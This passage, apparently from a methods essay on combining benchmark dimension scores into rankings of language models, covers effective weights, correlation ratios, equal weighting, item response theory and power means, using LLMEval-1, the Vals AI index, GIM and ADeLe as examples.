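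With only two models, the formula reduces to the dimension's share of the gap between their total scores. In the worked example with models A and B, writing adds 18.75 points to B's lead and reasoning subtracts 12.5, leaving a lead of 6.25. The effective weights are therefore 300% for writing and −200% for reasoning, which add up to 100% but are awkward to read as shares. A dimension has a negative effective weight whenever models with higher totals tend to score lower in it.

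### The calculation for LLMEval-1

The overall score in LLMEval-1 is the plain average of the five criteria, so each has a stated weight of 20%. The effective weights below are calculated from the mean stars that Zhang and colleagues published, since the study does not report effective weights.

| Criterion | Range, in stars | Standard deviation | Stated weight | Effective weight | Effective weight with z-scores |
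|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.933–2.709 | 0.248 | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Informativeness | 1.964–2.817 | 0.268 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Fluency | 2.408–2.870 | 0.144 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Coherence | 2.247–2.832 | 0.190 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 2.826–2.964 | 0.046 | 20% | 5% | 19% |

The effective weight of accuracy is 0.2 × 0.996 × 0.248 / 0.176 = 0.28, where 0.2 is the stated weight, 0.996 is the correlation between accuracy and the total, and 0.248 and 0.176 are the standard deviations of accuracy and the total. The effective weight of harmlessness is 0.2 × 0.911 × 0.046 / 0.176 = 0.048. The two correlations are similar, so the difference comes almost entirely from the narrow spread of the harmlessness scores. Removing harmlessness from the total would change the ranking only by slightly separating two models now tied for tenth place.

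The same thing happens in current indices. The table below uses the sector scores of the 15 highest-ranked models in the Vals AI index of 25 November 2026. The last two columns are again recalculated.

| Sector | Stated weight | Range of scores | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52% | 65.8–73.5 | 36% |
| Coding | 37% | 59.9–78.2 | 52% |
| Legal | 8% | 22.4–41.0 | 5% |
| Tax | 3% | 20.7–54.9 | 7% |

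Differences in total score among the leading models come mainly from coding, even though finance has the largest stated weight. Their coding scores are spread over 18 points, while their finance scores lie within 8 points of each other. Effective weights depend on which models are compared, so including the weaker models further down the list would change them.

The GDP shares are the right trade-offs for Vals AI to use if the aim is to estimate average performance over the four sectors, with each counted according to its size. This holds whatever the spread of scores in each sector, but it would be wrong to conclude from the shares that finance decides half of the ranking.

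The choice of scale can also change the effective weight while the stated weight stays the same. AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects, produces an Elo rating, calculated from comparisons between pairs of models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 before giving it a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 Elo points then adds 0.75 points to the index. With a divisor of 1,000, it would add 1.5 points, and the stated weight would still be 15%.

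### Should a dimension count if every model does well on it?

Standardising the scores would bring harmlessness back to about 19%, as the last column of the LLMEval-1 table shows. However, z-scores effectively divide each criterion's weight by the standard deviation of its scores. Averaging them therefore ranks the models exactly as if the evaluator had kept the star ratings and used weights that few people would defend: 52% for harmlessness, 17% for fluency, 13% for coherence, 10% for accuracy and 9% for informativeness.

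The z-scores also magnify chance. They give accuracy and harmlessness the same influence, which increases the influence of harmlessness, the criterion with more noise relative to the spread between models. Suppose a model averages 2.9 for harmlessness, with three stars on 90% of its answers and two stars on the rest. The standard deviation of its question scores is then 0.3, and with 453 questions the standard error of its average is 0.3 / √453 = 0.014 stars. That is small on a scale from 1 to 3, but it is about 30% of the spread between models. For accuracy, the standard error would be only about 18% of the spread, even if every answer were either completely right or wrong.

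Principal component analysis would do the opposite. Applied to the same star averages, it gives weights of about 28%, 30%, 16%, 21% and 5%, in the order of the table. Harmlessness then has both a small weight and a small spread, so its effective weight falls to 1%.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and informativeness, rather than harmlessness, distinguished the models, and planned to prioritise them in future work. Makers of indices often go further and remove tests that no longer separate models. Vals AI dropped its only legal test for this reason in May 2026, then added two harder legal tests in August. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in version 4.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered. The argument for removing such tests is that a test every model passes doesn't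 help anyone choose between models, and that the small differences that remain may be mostly chance.

On the other hand, a small difference between averages can reflect a large difference in failure rates. ChatYuan-Large, the lowest scorer on harmlessness, lost an average of 0.174 stars per answer, and Baichuan-7B-Align, the highest, lost 0.036. If each flawed answer lost one star, 17% of ChatYuan-Large's answers had a flaw, compared with fewer than 4% of Baichuan's. A company that offers a chatbot to children would have good reason to care about this difference. Removing a test can also leave out part of what an index is supposed to measure. For three months, the Vals Index gave legal work no weight, although it was still part of the economy.

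Both arguments seem right, but about different things. A criterion on which models hardly differ should hardly affect their order, however important it is. If a small difference does matter, the evaluator should give the criterion a larger stated weight or use a scale that deducts more for a harmful answer. In LLMEval-1, Baichuan overtakes Xunfei-xinghuo for third place when harmlessness has a stated weight above 27.5% and the other four criteria share the rest equally.

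### The correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights on two grounds. The weights can be negative, in which case they are not really shares of anything, and they capture only straight-line relationships between a dimension and the total. They propose a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio:

η_d² = Var(average total at each value of S_d) / Var(T)

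To calculate the correlation ratio, they plot the total against the dimension score, fit a smooth curve and divide the variance of the curve by the variance of the total. The result, between 0 and 1, is the fraction by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if everything being ranked had the same score in dimension d. When the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation r_d².

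Paruolo and colleagues applied the correlation ratio to six indices of countries and universities, and the ratios seldom matched the stated weights. The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy a weight of 33% and enrolment in education 11%, but their correlation ratios were 0.80 and 0.81. The four indicators in that index are so closely correlated that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, the teacher-student ratio had a stated weight of 20%, but its correlation ratio was 9% of the total for all the indicators.

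The largest discrepancy was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two of the five components each had a weight of 2/7. Holding one of them constant would have reduced the variance of the totals by roughly two thirds, and holding the other constant would have reduced it by less than a tenth. Some components of this index were negatively correlated. The 2010 version of the Human Development Index gave equal weights to three components and had ratios between 0.84 and 0.90, close to what its makers intended.

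For LLMEval-1, the squared correlations with the total are 0.99 for accuracy, 0.97 for informativeness, fluency and coherence, and 0.83 for harmlessness. Harmlessness has an effective weight of 5%, but by this measure it looks almost as influential as the other criteria. This is because models that gave harmless answers also tended to give accurate ones, so either criterion predicts the total well. If harmlessness had a stated weight of zero, its squared correlation with the total would still be 0.81.

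That seems a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what a dimension contributes. The correlation ratio measures how well a dimension alone predicts the total, which helps in deciding whether a shorter test would be enough. The effective weight measures how much of the difference between totals comes from the dimension, and it is 0 when the stated weight is 0. Evaluators of language models will usually want the effective weight, and they can check it for negative values.

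### Setting weights to reach a wanted influence

If stated weights don't produce the influence an evaluator wants, the evaluator can try to calculate weights that do. Paruolo and colleagues solved this problem for the linear case. For any desired ratios between the squared correlations, exactly one set of weights produces those ratios and adds up to 1, but some of the weights may be negative. They tested this on five indices, using the stated weights as the desired influence, and only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all positive weights.

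When scores are strongly correlated, positive weights may be unable to give them the influence an evaluator wants. Suppose that reasoning and coding scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, and that an evaluator wants reasoning to have three times the influence of coding, measured by squared correlation with the total. If coding gets no weight, the total is the reasoning score, and coding still has a squared correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 with it. With any positive weight, coding has more than 81% of the influence of reasoning. The only weights that give the wanted ratio are about 305% for reasoning and −205% for coding, so a model would lower its total by getting better at coding.

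Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the approach to curved relationships. A program tries different weights and looks for those that minimise

Σ (wanted share of influence − actual share of influence)²

where the shares are correlation ratios rescaled to add up to 1. This gives the closest available weights when an exact match doesn't exist. Becker and colleagues also split each correlation ratio into two parts. They first predict a dimension's scores from all the other dimensions and keep only the unpredictable remainder. The correlation ratio between this remainder and the total is the dimension's own part, and the rest is due to its correlation with other dimensions. If nearly all of the influence is of the second kind, changing the weight will have little effect. If the second part is negative, the dimension works against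 the others, and they regard this as a sign of a conceptual problem with it.

The impossibility is partly a result of how these studies define influence. As a dimension's stated weight rises from 0 to 100%, its effective weight also rises from 0 to 100%, so an evaluator can choose a stated weight that gives any effective weight in between. To give harmlessness an effective weight of 20% in LLMEval-1, the evaluator would need a stated weight of about 55%, with 11% for each of the other criteria. This brings back the problem with z-scores, because the less the models differ in a dimension, the more each small difference has to count. Calculating the required stated weight is more useful as a check than as a way to set weights. If a dimension needs a weight of 55% to have any noticeable influence, its questions are too easy or its marks too coarse.

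### Counting one ability twice

Correlation between dimensions can also give one ability more weight than anyone intended. Paruolo and colleagues describe a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work. The three scores have equal weights and equal spreads, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. The squared correlations with the total are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. The effective weights are 23%, 39% and 39%, so a professor who publishes a lot has reason to complain that research counts for less than a third.

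In LLMEval-1, accuracy and informativeness have a correlation of 0.98 across the 12 models and together account for 58% of the differences between totals. Part of this correlation comes from the grading instructions. The three-star description for informativeness was "Information is correct and sufficient", so a thorough answer with wrong facts could lose stars on both criteria. Rewriting the description to cover only completeness would fix this double counting.

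Overlap in the content of their questions or criteria seems a better reason to merge two dimensions than a high correlation alone. Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at most things, so two abilities can have a correlation of 0.9 across models even if graders judge completely different qualities. Merging reasoning and translation because their scores correlate would hide the occasional model that is good at only one of them, and such models are a main reason for reporting dimensions separately. A high correlation is still a reason to look for overlap in content.

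When scores overlap, the evaluator can average them first and give the group a single weight. Vals AI averages three coding tests into one sector score, so replacing one test with another leaves the stated weight of coding at 37%. Artificial Analysis scores the same 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions for accuracy (10%) and for avoiding false answers (5%), but both weights fall within the 25% for the general category. Grouping limits the double counting to that category, although a test in one category can still overlap with a test in another.

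### When equal weights are good enough

Psychologists have found that equal weights often predict a measurable outcome nearly as well as the best possible weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study that used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's average judgment had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings. Weights fitted to half of the students reached 0.38 on the other half, and equal weights reached 0.48.

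The table shows the correlations between predictions and outcomes for this study and two others that Dawes summarises.

| What the researchers predicted | People measured | Variables | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data | Best possible weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
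| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Fitted weights did best only in the largest study. With little data, fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes puts the minimum at about 15 to 20 observations per variable, and LLMEval-1 has only 12 models for five criteria. Fitting a weight to each of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index would require at least 135 models and a measure of how useful each one turned out to be.

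Equal weights also do well because the exact weights often matter little. Dawes describes the best solution as a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, and the correlation is higher if X and Y are positively correlated. Dawes credits Wilks (1938) with first pointing this out and lists Wainer (1976) among those who studied it later.

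The result holds only if a higher score in each dimension points to a better outcome and the dimensions are not negatively correlated. The scores also need a common scale before weighting. Dawes standardises all variables and calls equal weighting of raw, incomparable ones "nonsensical". The fixed conversion to 0–100 puts star grades on a common scale.

LLMEval-1 meets these conditions easily. Any total calculated with positive weights has a correlation of at least 0.91 with the equally weighted total. This minimum is the lowest correlation between any single criterion and the equally weighted total, and combining criteria can't lower it. For the 15 leading models in the Vals Index, the correlation between the published total and one with equal weights for the four sectors is only 0.77. Claude Fable 5.2, which is first with the GDP weights, would be eighth with equal weights, and Gemini 4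 Neon would be first. Fable has the highest scores in finance and coding but scores much lower than Neon in legal work and tax.

Two totals can also be highly correlated and still order closely scored models differently, as with Xunfei and Baichuan. Dawes's studies concern predictions of an outcome that was later measured. Most rankings of language models have no such outcome, so the studies aren't evidence that equal weights reflect what users value. They do suggest that, when dimensions rise and fall together, it is rarely worth arguing over whether accuracy should count for 20% or 25%.

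## Dimensions of unequal difficulty

A percentage score depends on the questions as well as on the model, so 70% in one dimension and 70% in another need not mean equal ability. The 15 leading models in the Vals Index score between 22 and 41 in legal work and between 66 and 74 in finance, but the legal scores come from the harder tests that Vals AI added in August. The same models would have scored higher on easier legal tests, so the gap alone doesn't show that they are much worse at law than at finance.

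### The lowest bar and the weakest ability

The lowest bar on a chart of dimension scores may not show a model's weakest ability, although readers tend to assume it does. Taschetto and Fileto give a probable example in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*. They tested ten models on the multiple-choice questions of ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, and estimated each model's abilities on a scale based on human candidates' answers, where 0 is roughly the average candidate and one unit is roughly one standard deviation. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3.

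| Domain | Correct answers | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84.4% | 2.68 |
| Natural sciences | 95.6% | 2.64 |
| Human sciences | 100% | 2.79 |
| Languages | 97.8% | 2.32 |

o3 has its lowest percentage in mathematics but its lowest ability in languages, even though it got only one of 45 language questions wrong. The mathematics questions are much harder for human candidates, so 84% there is at least as impressive as 98% in languages. The exact order of the four abilities is less certain, because a single wrong answer can change the ability estimate a lot when a model gets nearly everything right.

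A model's score can also change because the mix of questions changed, even if the model did not. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones. On a test with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, it scores 76%. If the evaluator changes the test to 50 of each, the same model scores 55%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect with real data. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% on about 3,800 questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would have lowered its score to below 40%.

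Comparing models within a dimension is safer, as long as they all answer the same questions. A model that leads by 10 points on a hard dimension is still ahead. Difficulty matters again when the evaluator averages dimensions, because it affects how many points a model gains from a given lead in ability.

### What a gain is worth

Suppose model A scores 90 on an easy dimension and 20 on a hard one, and model B scores 80 and 30. Their averages are equal. They are no longer equal if the evaluator first converts each share of correct answers, p, to log-odds:

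log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| | Easy, % | Hard, % | Average, % | Easy, log-odds | Hard, log-odds | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 2.20 | −1.39 | 0.41 |
| Model B | 80 | 30 | 55 | 1.39 | −0.85 | 0.27 |

Averaging percentages counts every additional correct answer equally, so going from 80% to 90% is worth as much as going from 20% to 30%. Averaging log-odds counts two gains as equal if they multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, while going from 20% to 30% multiplies them by only 1.71. A's lead on the easy dimension therefore counts for more than B's lead on the hard one when log-odds are averaged.

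Percentages seem right for a reader who wants to know how many tasks a model will complete, if the questions resemble those tasks. Log-odds suit a reader who cares about reliability, because a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures, counts for more (0.70) than a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41). But on a 100-question test, the rise from 98% to 99% is a single answer, so log-odds also magnify chance near the ends of the scale. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to adjust it before averaging.

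Log-odds are less sensitive than percentages to the difficulty of the questions. Suppose the evaluator replaces the hard questions with easier ones that raise every model's log-odds by 1. A's score on that dimension rises from 20% to 40% and B's from 30% to 54%. B now leads by 1.7 points in the average of percentages, although neither model has changed. In the average of log-odds, A still leads by 0.14. A's lead stays the same because the easier questions add the same amount to both models' log-odds, which is also the central assumption of the simplest model in item response theory.

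### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from human testing that separate the ability of a test-taker from the properties of the questions. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the section on graders used in an extended form with a term for the grader's severity. For questions that are either right or wrong, it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

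where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the same as saying that the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. A language model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With an ability of 1, it gets 88% of questions with a difficulty of −1 and 27% of questions with a difficulty of 2.

The formula converts a score of 70%, whose log-odds are 0.85, into an ability that depends on the difficulty of the questions. If all reasoning questions have a difficulty of 1 and all writing questions a difficulty of −1, a model that scores 70% on both has an ability of 1.85 in reasoning and −0.15 in writing, provided the two scales are comparable.

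The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak models:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model one unit above the question's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if a is 0.5 and an 88% chance if a is 2. For a model one unit below, the chances are 38% and 12%. Taschetto and Fileto use a version with a third parameter, c, for guessing, which keeps the probability from falling below c.

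A program estimates all these values together by looking for the ones that best predict the actual answers. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) alternate between improving the abilities with the question values fixed and improving the question values with the abilities fixed.

In the two-parameter model, a correct answer to a question with high discrimination raises the estimated ability more. *Position* (2025) therefore warns that two language models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu found such differences on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. In high school government and politics, the estimates for many models derived from Mistral differed systematically from those for other models with the same average score. The difference nearly disappeared when the average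 weighted each question by its discrimination. IRT thus also weights the questions, and like the weights from principal component analysis, its weights come from the tested models' results and not from a judgment about which questions matter.

### Stars and partial credit

Human grades are rarely just right or wrong. The graded response model handles a scale with several marks by giving each question one threshold for every mark above the lowest:

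P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Suppose a question on a three-star scale has thresholds of −1 for two stars and 1 for three stars, and a discrimination of 1. A language model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of at least two stars and a 27% chance of three. Subtracting gives 27% for one star, 46% for two and 27% for three, an average of 2 stars. With an ability of 1, the average is 2.38. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this statistical model for ratings by language models and notes that it becomes the two-parameter model when there are only two grades.

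Rubric scores can take many values between 0 and 1, so they would need too many thresholds. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, convert each question score p to log-odds and fit a straight line:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a(θ − b) + γ + chance error, with p′ = 0.998p + 0.001

Here γ is the grader's leniency. The small adjustment from p to p′ keeps scores of 0 and 1 from becoming infinite, but it also determines the transformed value of a perfect score. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, a score of 0.95 becomes 2.9 and a score of 1 becomes 6.9. The last 5 percentage points therefore count for more than the 45 before them, which is hard to justify when the last item in a rubric may be a minor detail.

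### What dimensions must share

The scale of abilities has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose both. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because the difference θ − b stays the same. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations doesn't change any prediction either.

Takayama and Shimizu scale ability separately in each subject of MMLU, so that a large reference group of models has a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 in psychology and an ability of 1 in algebra both mean one standard deviation above the average model. Like z-scores, these abilities don't show whether models in general are better at psychology or at algebra. They describe their scales as "not directly comparable across subjects".

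If two tests measure the same ability, questions that appear in both can link their scales. The difference between a shared question's difficulty on the two scales shows how far apart the scales' zero points are. Reasoning and writing have no such questions, so comparing their difficulty requires another common reference. This can be a single ability that supposedly underlies all the questions, a written description of difficulty levels, or a group of people who took both tests.

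### One ability for all questions

GIM, a benchmark from Meta, measures a single ability. It has 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning, and experts wrote rubrics for 528 of them, with a median of six criteria per rubric. Patel and colleagues tested 53 configurations, most of which were a model set to a particular level of thinking effort. Five language models did the grading, with no human graders.

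Once the question values are known, the ability estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from each answer. For questions with a discrimination of 1 and an average grader, each answer's estimate is the log-odds of its score plus the question's difficulty. Suppose a model scores 82% on a question with a difficulty of −1 and 18% on one with a difficulty of 2. The log-odds are about 1.5 and −1.5, so both answers give an ability of about 0.5. If the answer to the harder question is missing, the estimate is still about 0.5, while the plain average rises from 50% to 82%.

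Models running at high effort sometimes return empty or cut-off answers. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort failed on 2.3% of attempts, which put its plain average slightly below that of the next lower setting. Patel and colleagues attribute these failures to infrastructure and treat them as missing, which puts the highest setting ahead. If a model instead used up its allowance by thinking for too long, a zero would be fairer, since its users would also get no answer.

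Otherwise, the more complicated method changes little. Across 47 configurations, the estimated ability and the plain average correlate at about 0.99. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, reached a similar conclusion with simulated data. When every system answered every question, plain averages and the two-parameter model both ranked all systems correctly. When a third of the results were missing and some systems took only easy tests, the rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.81 for plain averages and stayed at about 1 for the two-parameter model. Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model, so the simulation shows how well the method works when its assumptions are true.

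GIM scores each category by applying the same formula to that category's questions, using the difficulties from the whole benchmark. Reasoning questions are among the hardest and instruction-following questions among the easiest, so percentages would make most models look weak at reasoning. However, a model's estimated abilities in the categories are mostly within a few tenths of a unit of its overall ability.

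These flat profiles show where one model differs from the others, but they can't show a weakness that all the models share. If every tested model were bad at spatial reasoning, the program would assign the spatial questions a high difficulty, and every model's spatial ability would look normal. The evaluator needs a reference other than the tested models to tell hard questions from weak models.

### Written levels of difficulty

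Zhou and colleagues avoid the dependence on other models by having the difficulty judged directly. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including ones for logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A rubric describes each level from 0 to 5 and above, with example questions. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

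To estimate a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues select questions that are rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right. Repeating the hardest questions would lower its average score but not its ability, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Testing another model wouldn't change its ability either.

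The levels also help to predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program that estimates the chance of success on a question from its levels on the 18 scales and how easy the answer is to guess. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program's estimate is higher for the first about 84% of the time on unseen questions from the benchmarks it was trained on, and 75% on new benchmarks. Using the model's average accuracy as the estimate would do no better than chance, because it is the same for every question.

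ADeLe's ability scores have their own weaknesses. A question that needs level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in chemistry counts toward the mathematics score but not the chemistry score, so a model that fails it for lack of chemistry looks worse at mathematics. The set also has few questions at the highest level, so the best models' scores, some of which are above 5, are partly extrapolated.

Level 4 on one scale may also not be as demanding as level 4 on another. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by linking the levels to the world population. ADeLe's working assumption was that each level up makes success ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. Because none of the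 groups tested represents the world population, they asked language models to estimate what share of all people would answer each question correctly. They then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level.

| Scale | Success becomes rarer per level by a factor of | Over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed for the task) | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
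| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Comprehension; spatial reasoning | About 1 | About 1 |

If these estimates are even roughly right, ADeLe's levels are not comparable across scales without correction. A model that is three levels above another in both knowledge and attention is ahead by very different amounts on the two scales, by human standards.

However, the correction is unreliable. Romero and colleagues tested their method by having language models predict the results of a whole sample from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates, while the subgroups' unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Predicting the whole world's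 results from a sample of schoolchildren is harder than either test. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher levels even had lower estimated difficulty, probably because there were too few questions.

A human reference that needs no extrapolation, like the ENEM candidates, is more trustworthy. An ability of 2.68 on the ENEM scale describes a model's position among Brazilian university applicants. This claim is clear, though narrower than "human level".

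### Four abilities instead of one

All of these methods assume that a question has one difficulty for everybody. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, makes the same assumption about whole benchmarks and combines each model's benchmark scores into one measure of ability. The assumption fails when the comparison includes people, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people do very well on abstract picture puzzles and barely better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the reverse.

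An extension of the index from 2026 therefore gives each model four abilities, which its creators named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) and legacy question answering. The expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 + a_3θ_3 + a_4θ_4 − b)))

where c is the score of random guessing and each a is the benchmark's reliance on one ability. Nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, take part as additional test-takers.

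The best models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence, they probably ranked between average humans and experts. The human lead on legacy question answering means little because nobody had tested the newest models on those old benchmarks.

Results existed for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, too few to determine four abilities. Repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities until its creators added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, and put the best models below average humans on fluid intelligence. The comparison with people therefore depends partly on these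 assumptions.

### Too few models and too few grades

Human evaluations seldom have enough data for IRT. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the estimated difficulty and discrimination of questions shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error requires four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces noise in its answers but doesn't add a new test-taker. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that benchmarks typically have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that the abilities of language models may form clusters rather than the smooth spread that standard methods assume.

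*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimated difficulties from 12 models, then left out one model at a time and found that the estimates stayed stable. But any two of these sets of estimates share at least ten models. If most of the models have the same weakness, the estimates can be stable and still misleading for a model that doesn't have it.

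LLMEval-1 had 12 models. For its three-star scale, the graded response model needs two thresholds and a discrimination for each question, or 1,359 values for 453 questions. Each question's three values would be estimated from 12 answers, with three grades per answer on each criterion. GIM could fit its statistical model because language models supplied over a million scores. If different people marked different dimensions, the estimated difficulties would also reflect how strictly each person graded.

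A fitted statistical model may still describe the data badly. In MMLU's high school mathematics, Takayama and Shimizu found that 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, meaning that language models with higher estimated ability were no more likely to answer them correctly. An ability score for that subject therefore depends on the other 149 questions, most of which also separated the models weakly.

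Abilities are also harder to check than percentages. In the ENEM results, Llama 4 Scout got 27% of the mathematics questions right and has an ability of 0.80, while Llama 4 Maverick got 32% right but has an ability of −0.62. This may be because the two models answered different questions correctly, but the gap is so large that a mistake in the table seems at least as likely, and readers can't tell which from the published scores. Evaluators who use IRT can make the results easier to read by converting each ability into an expected percentage on a fixed, published set of questions.

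### A reference score beside each dimension

For most human evaluations, printing a reference score next to each dimension score is enough, and no statistical model is needed. If a model gets 40% in reasoning and 75% in writing, and human experts get 35% and 95% on the same questions, a reader can see that reasoning is not the model's weak point. Where experts are too expensive, an older, well-known language model can serve as the reference, though this shows only how the new model compares with the old one.

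Human reference scores are informative only if the evaluator collects them carefully. The participants should answer the same questions as the models, and the same graders should mark both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. The report should describe who the participants were, how much time they had and which tools they could use. On GIM, Patel and colleagues gave 246 people AI tools and about 15 minutes per problem. The average participant ranked near the middle, and a selected group of 15 scored above the best model. Both results would probably have been different with an hour per problem or without AI.

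A reference score does not correct for missing answers or for changes to the test over time. For a changed test, the simplest remedy is to run a few old models on the new questions. If their scores fall by 20 points too, the new questions are harder. Item response theory (IRT) is worth the effort when the old models can't be rerun, or when many models have each answered a different part of a large question set and enough questions overlap to link them.

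## Whether strength in one dimension may offset weakness in another

A reference score can show that a model is weak in one dimension, but the evaluator still has to decide how much that weakness should lower the total. In an equally weighted sum, 10 more points in writing fully compensate for 10 fewer in reasoning. This makes sense for some uses of a model but is misleading for others. Several other rules for combining scores limit or prevent such compensation.

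### The same scores under five rules

Suppose an even model scores 60 in both reasoning and writing, while an uneven model scores 30 in reasoning and 90 in writing. The last two columns show how much the uneven model's total rises if it gains one point in reasoning or one point in writing.

| Rule | Calculation for the uneven model | Even model | Uneven model | One more point in reasoning | One more point in writing |
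|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (30 + 90) / 2 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | √(30 × 90) | 60 | 52 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/30 + 1/90) | 60 | 45 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | Lower of 30 and 90 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 40 in each dimension | 30 is below 40 | Pass | Fail | No change | No change |

The first four rules belong to one family, the power means:

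M_p = ((S_1^p + S_2^p + … + S_D^p) / D)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The evaluator can weight the dimensions unequally by replacing 1/D with w_d.

The exponent p sets how many points a model must gain in a stronger dimension to offset one point lost in a weaker one. With equal weights and for small changes, that number is about (stronger score / weaker score)^(1−p). The uneven model's writing score is three times its reasoning score, so offsetting a lost point in reasoning takes one more point in writing under the arithmetic mean, three under the geometric mean and nine under the harmonic mean.

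A lower p doesn't always change the ranking. In the worked example from the first section, A scores 70 in reasoning and 50 in writing, while B scores 45 and 87.5. B leads by 66.3 to 60 on the arithmetic mean, by 62.7 to 59.2 on the geometric mean and by 59.4 to 58.3 on the harmonic mean. A overtakes B only when p falls below about −1.5.

If the evaluator sets pass marks, a model that scores below the mark in any dimension fails, however strong it is elsewhere. The evaluator can still allow full compensation among the models that pass by ranking them on their arithmetic means. A small difference in one score can then decide the result. With a pass mark of 40 in both dimensions, a model with 39 and 95 fails, while one with 41 and 41 passes. But a pass mark is easy to explain, and the evaluator can set it separately for each dimension. A hospital could require 90 for safe advice and 50 for style.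 Setting minimums like these seems closer to how people choose a tool for serious work than using a power mean with any value of p.

### The ten-domain AGI score

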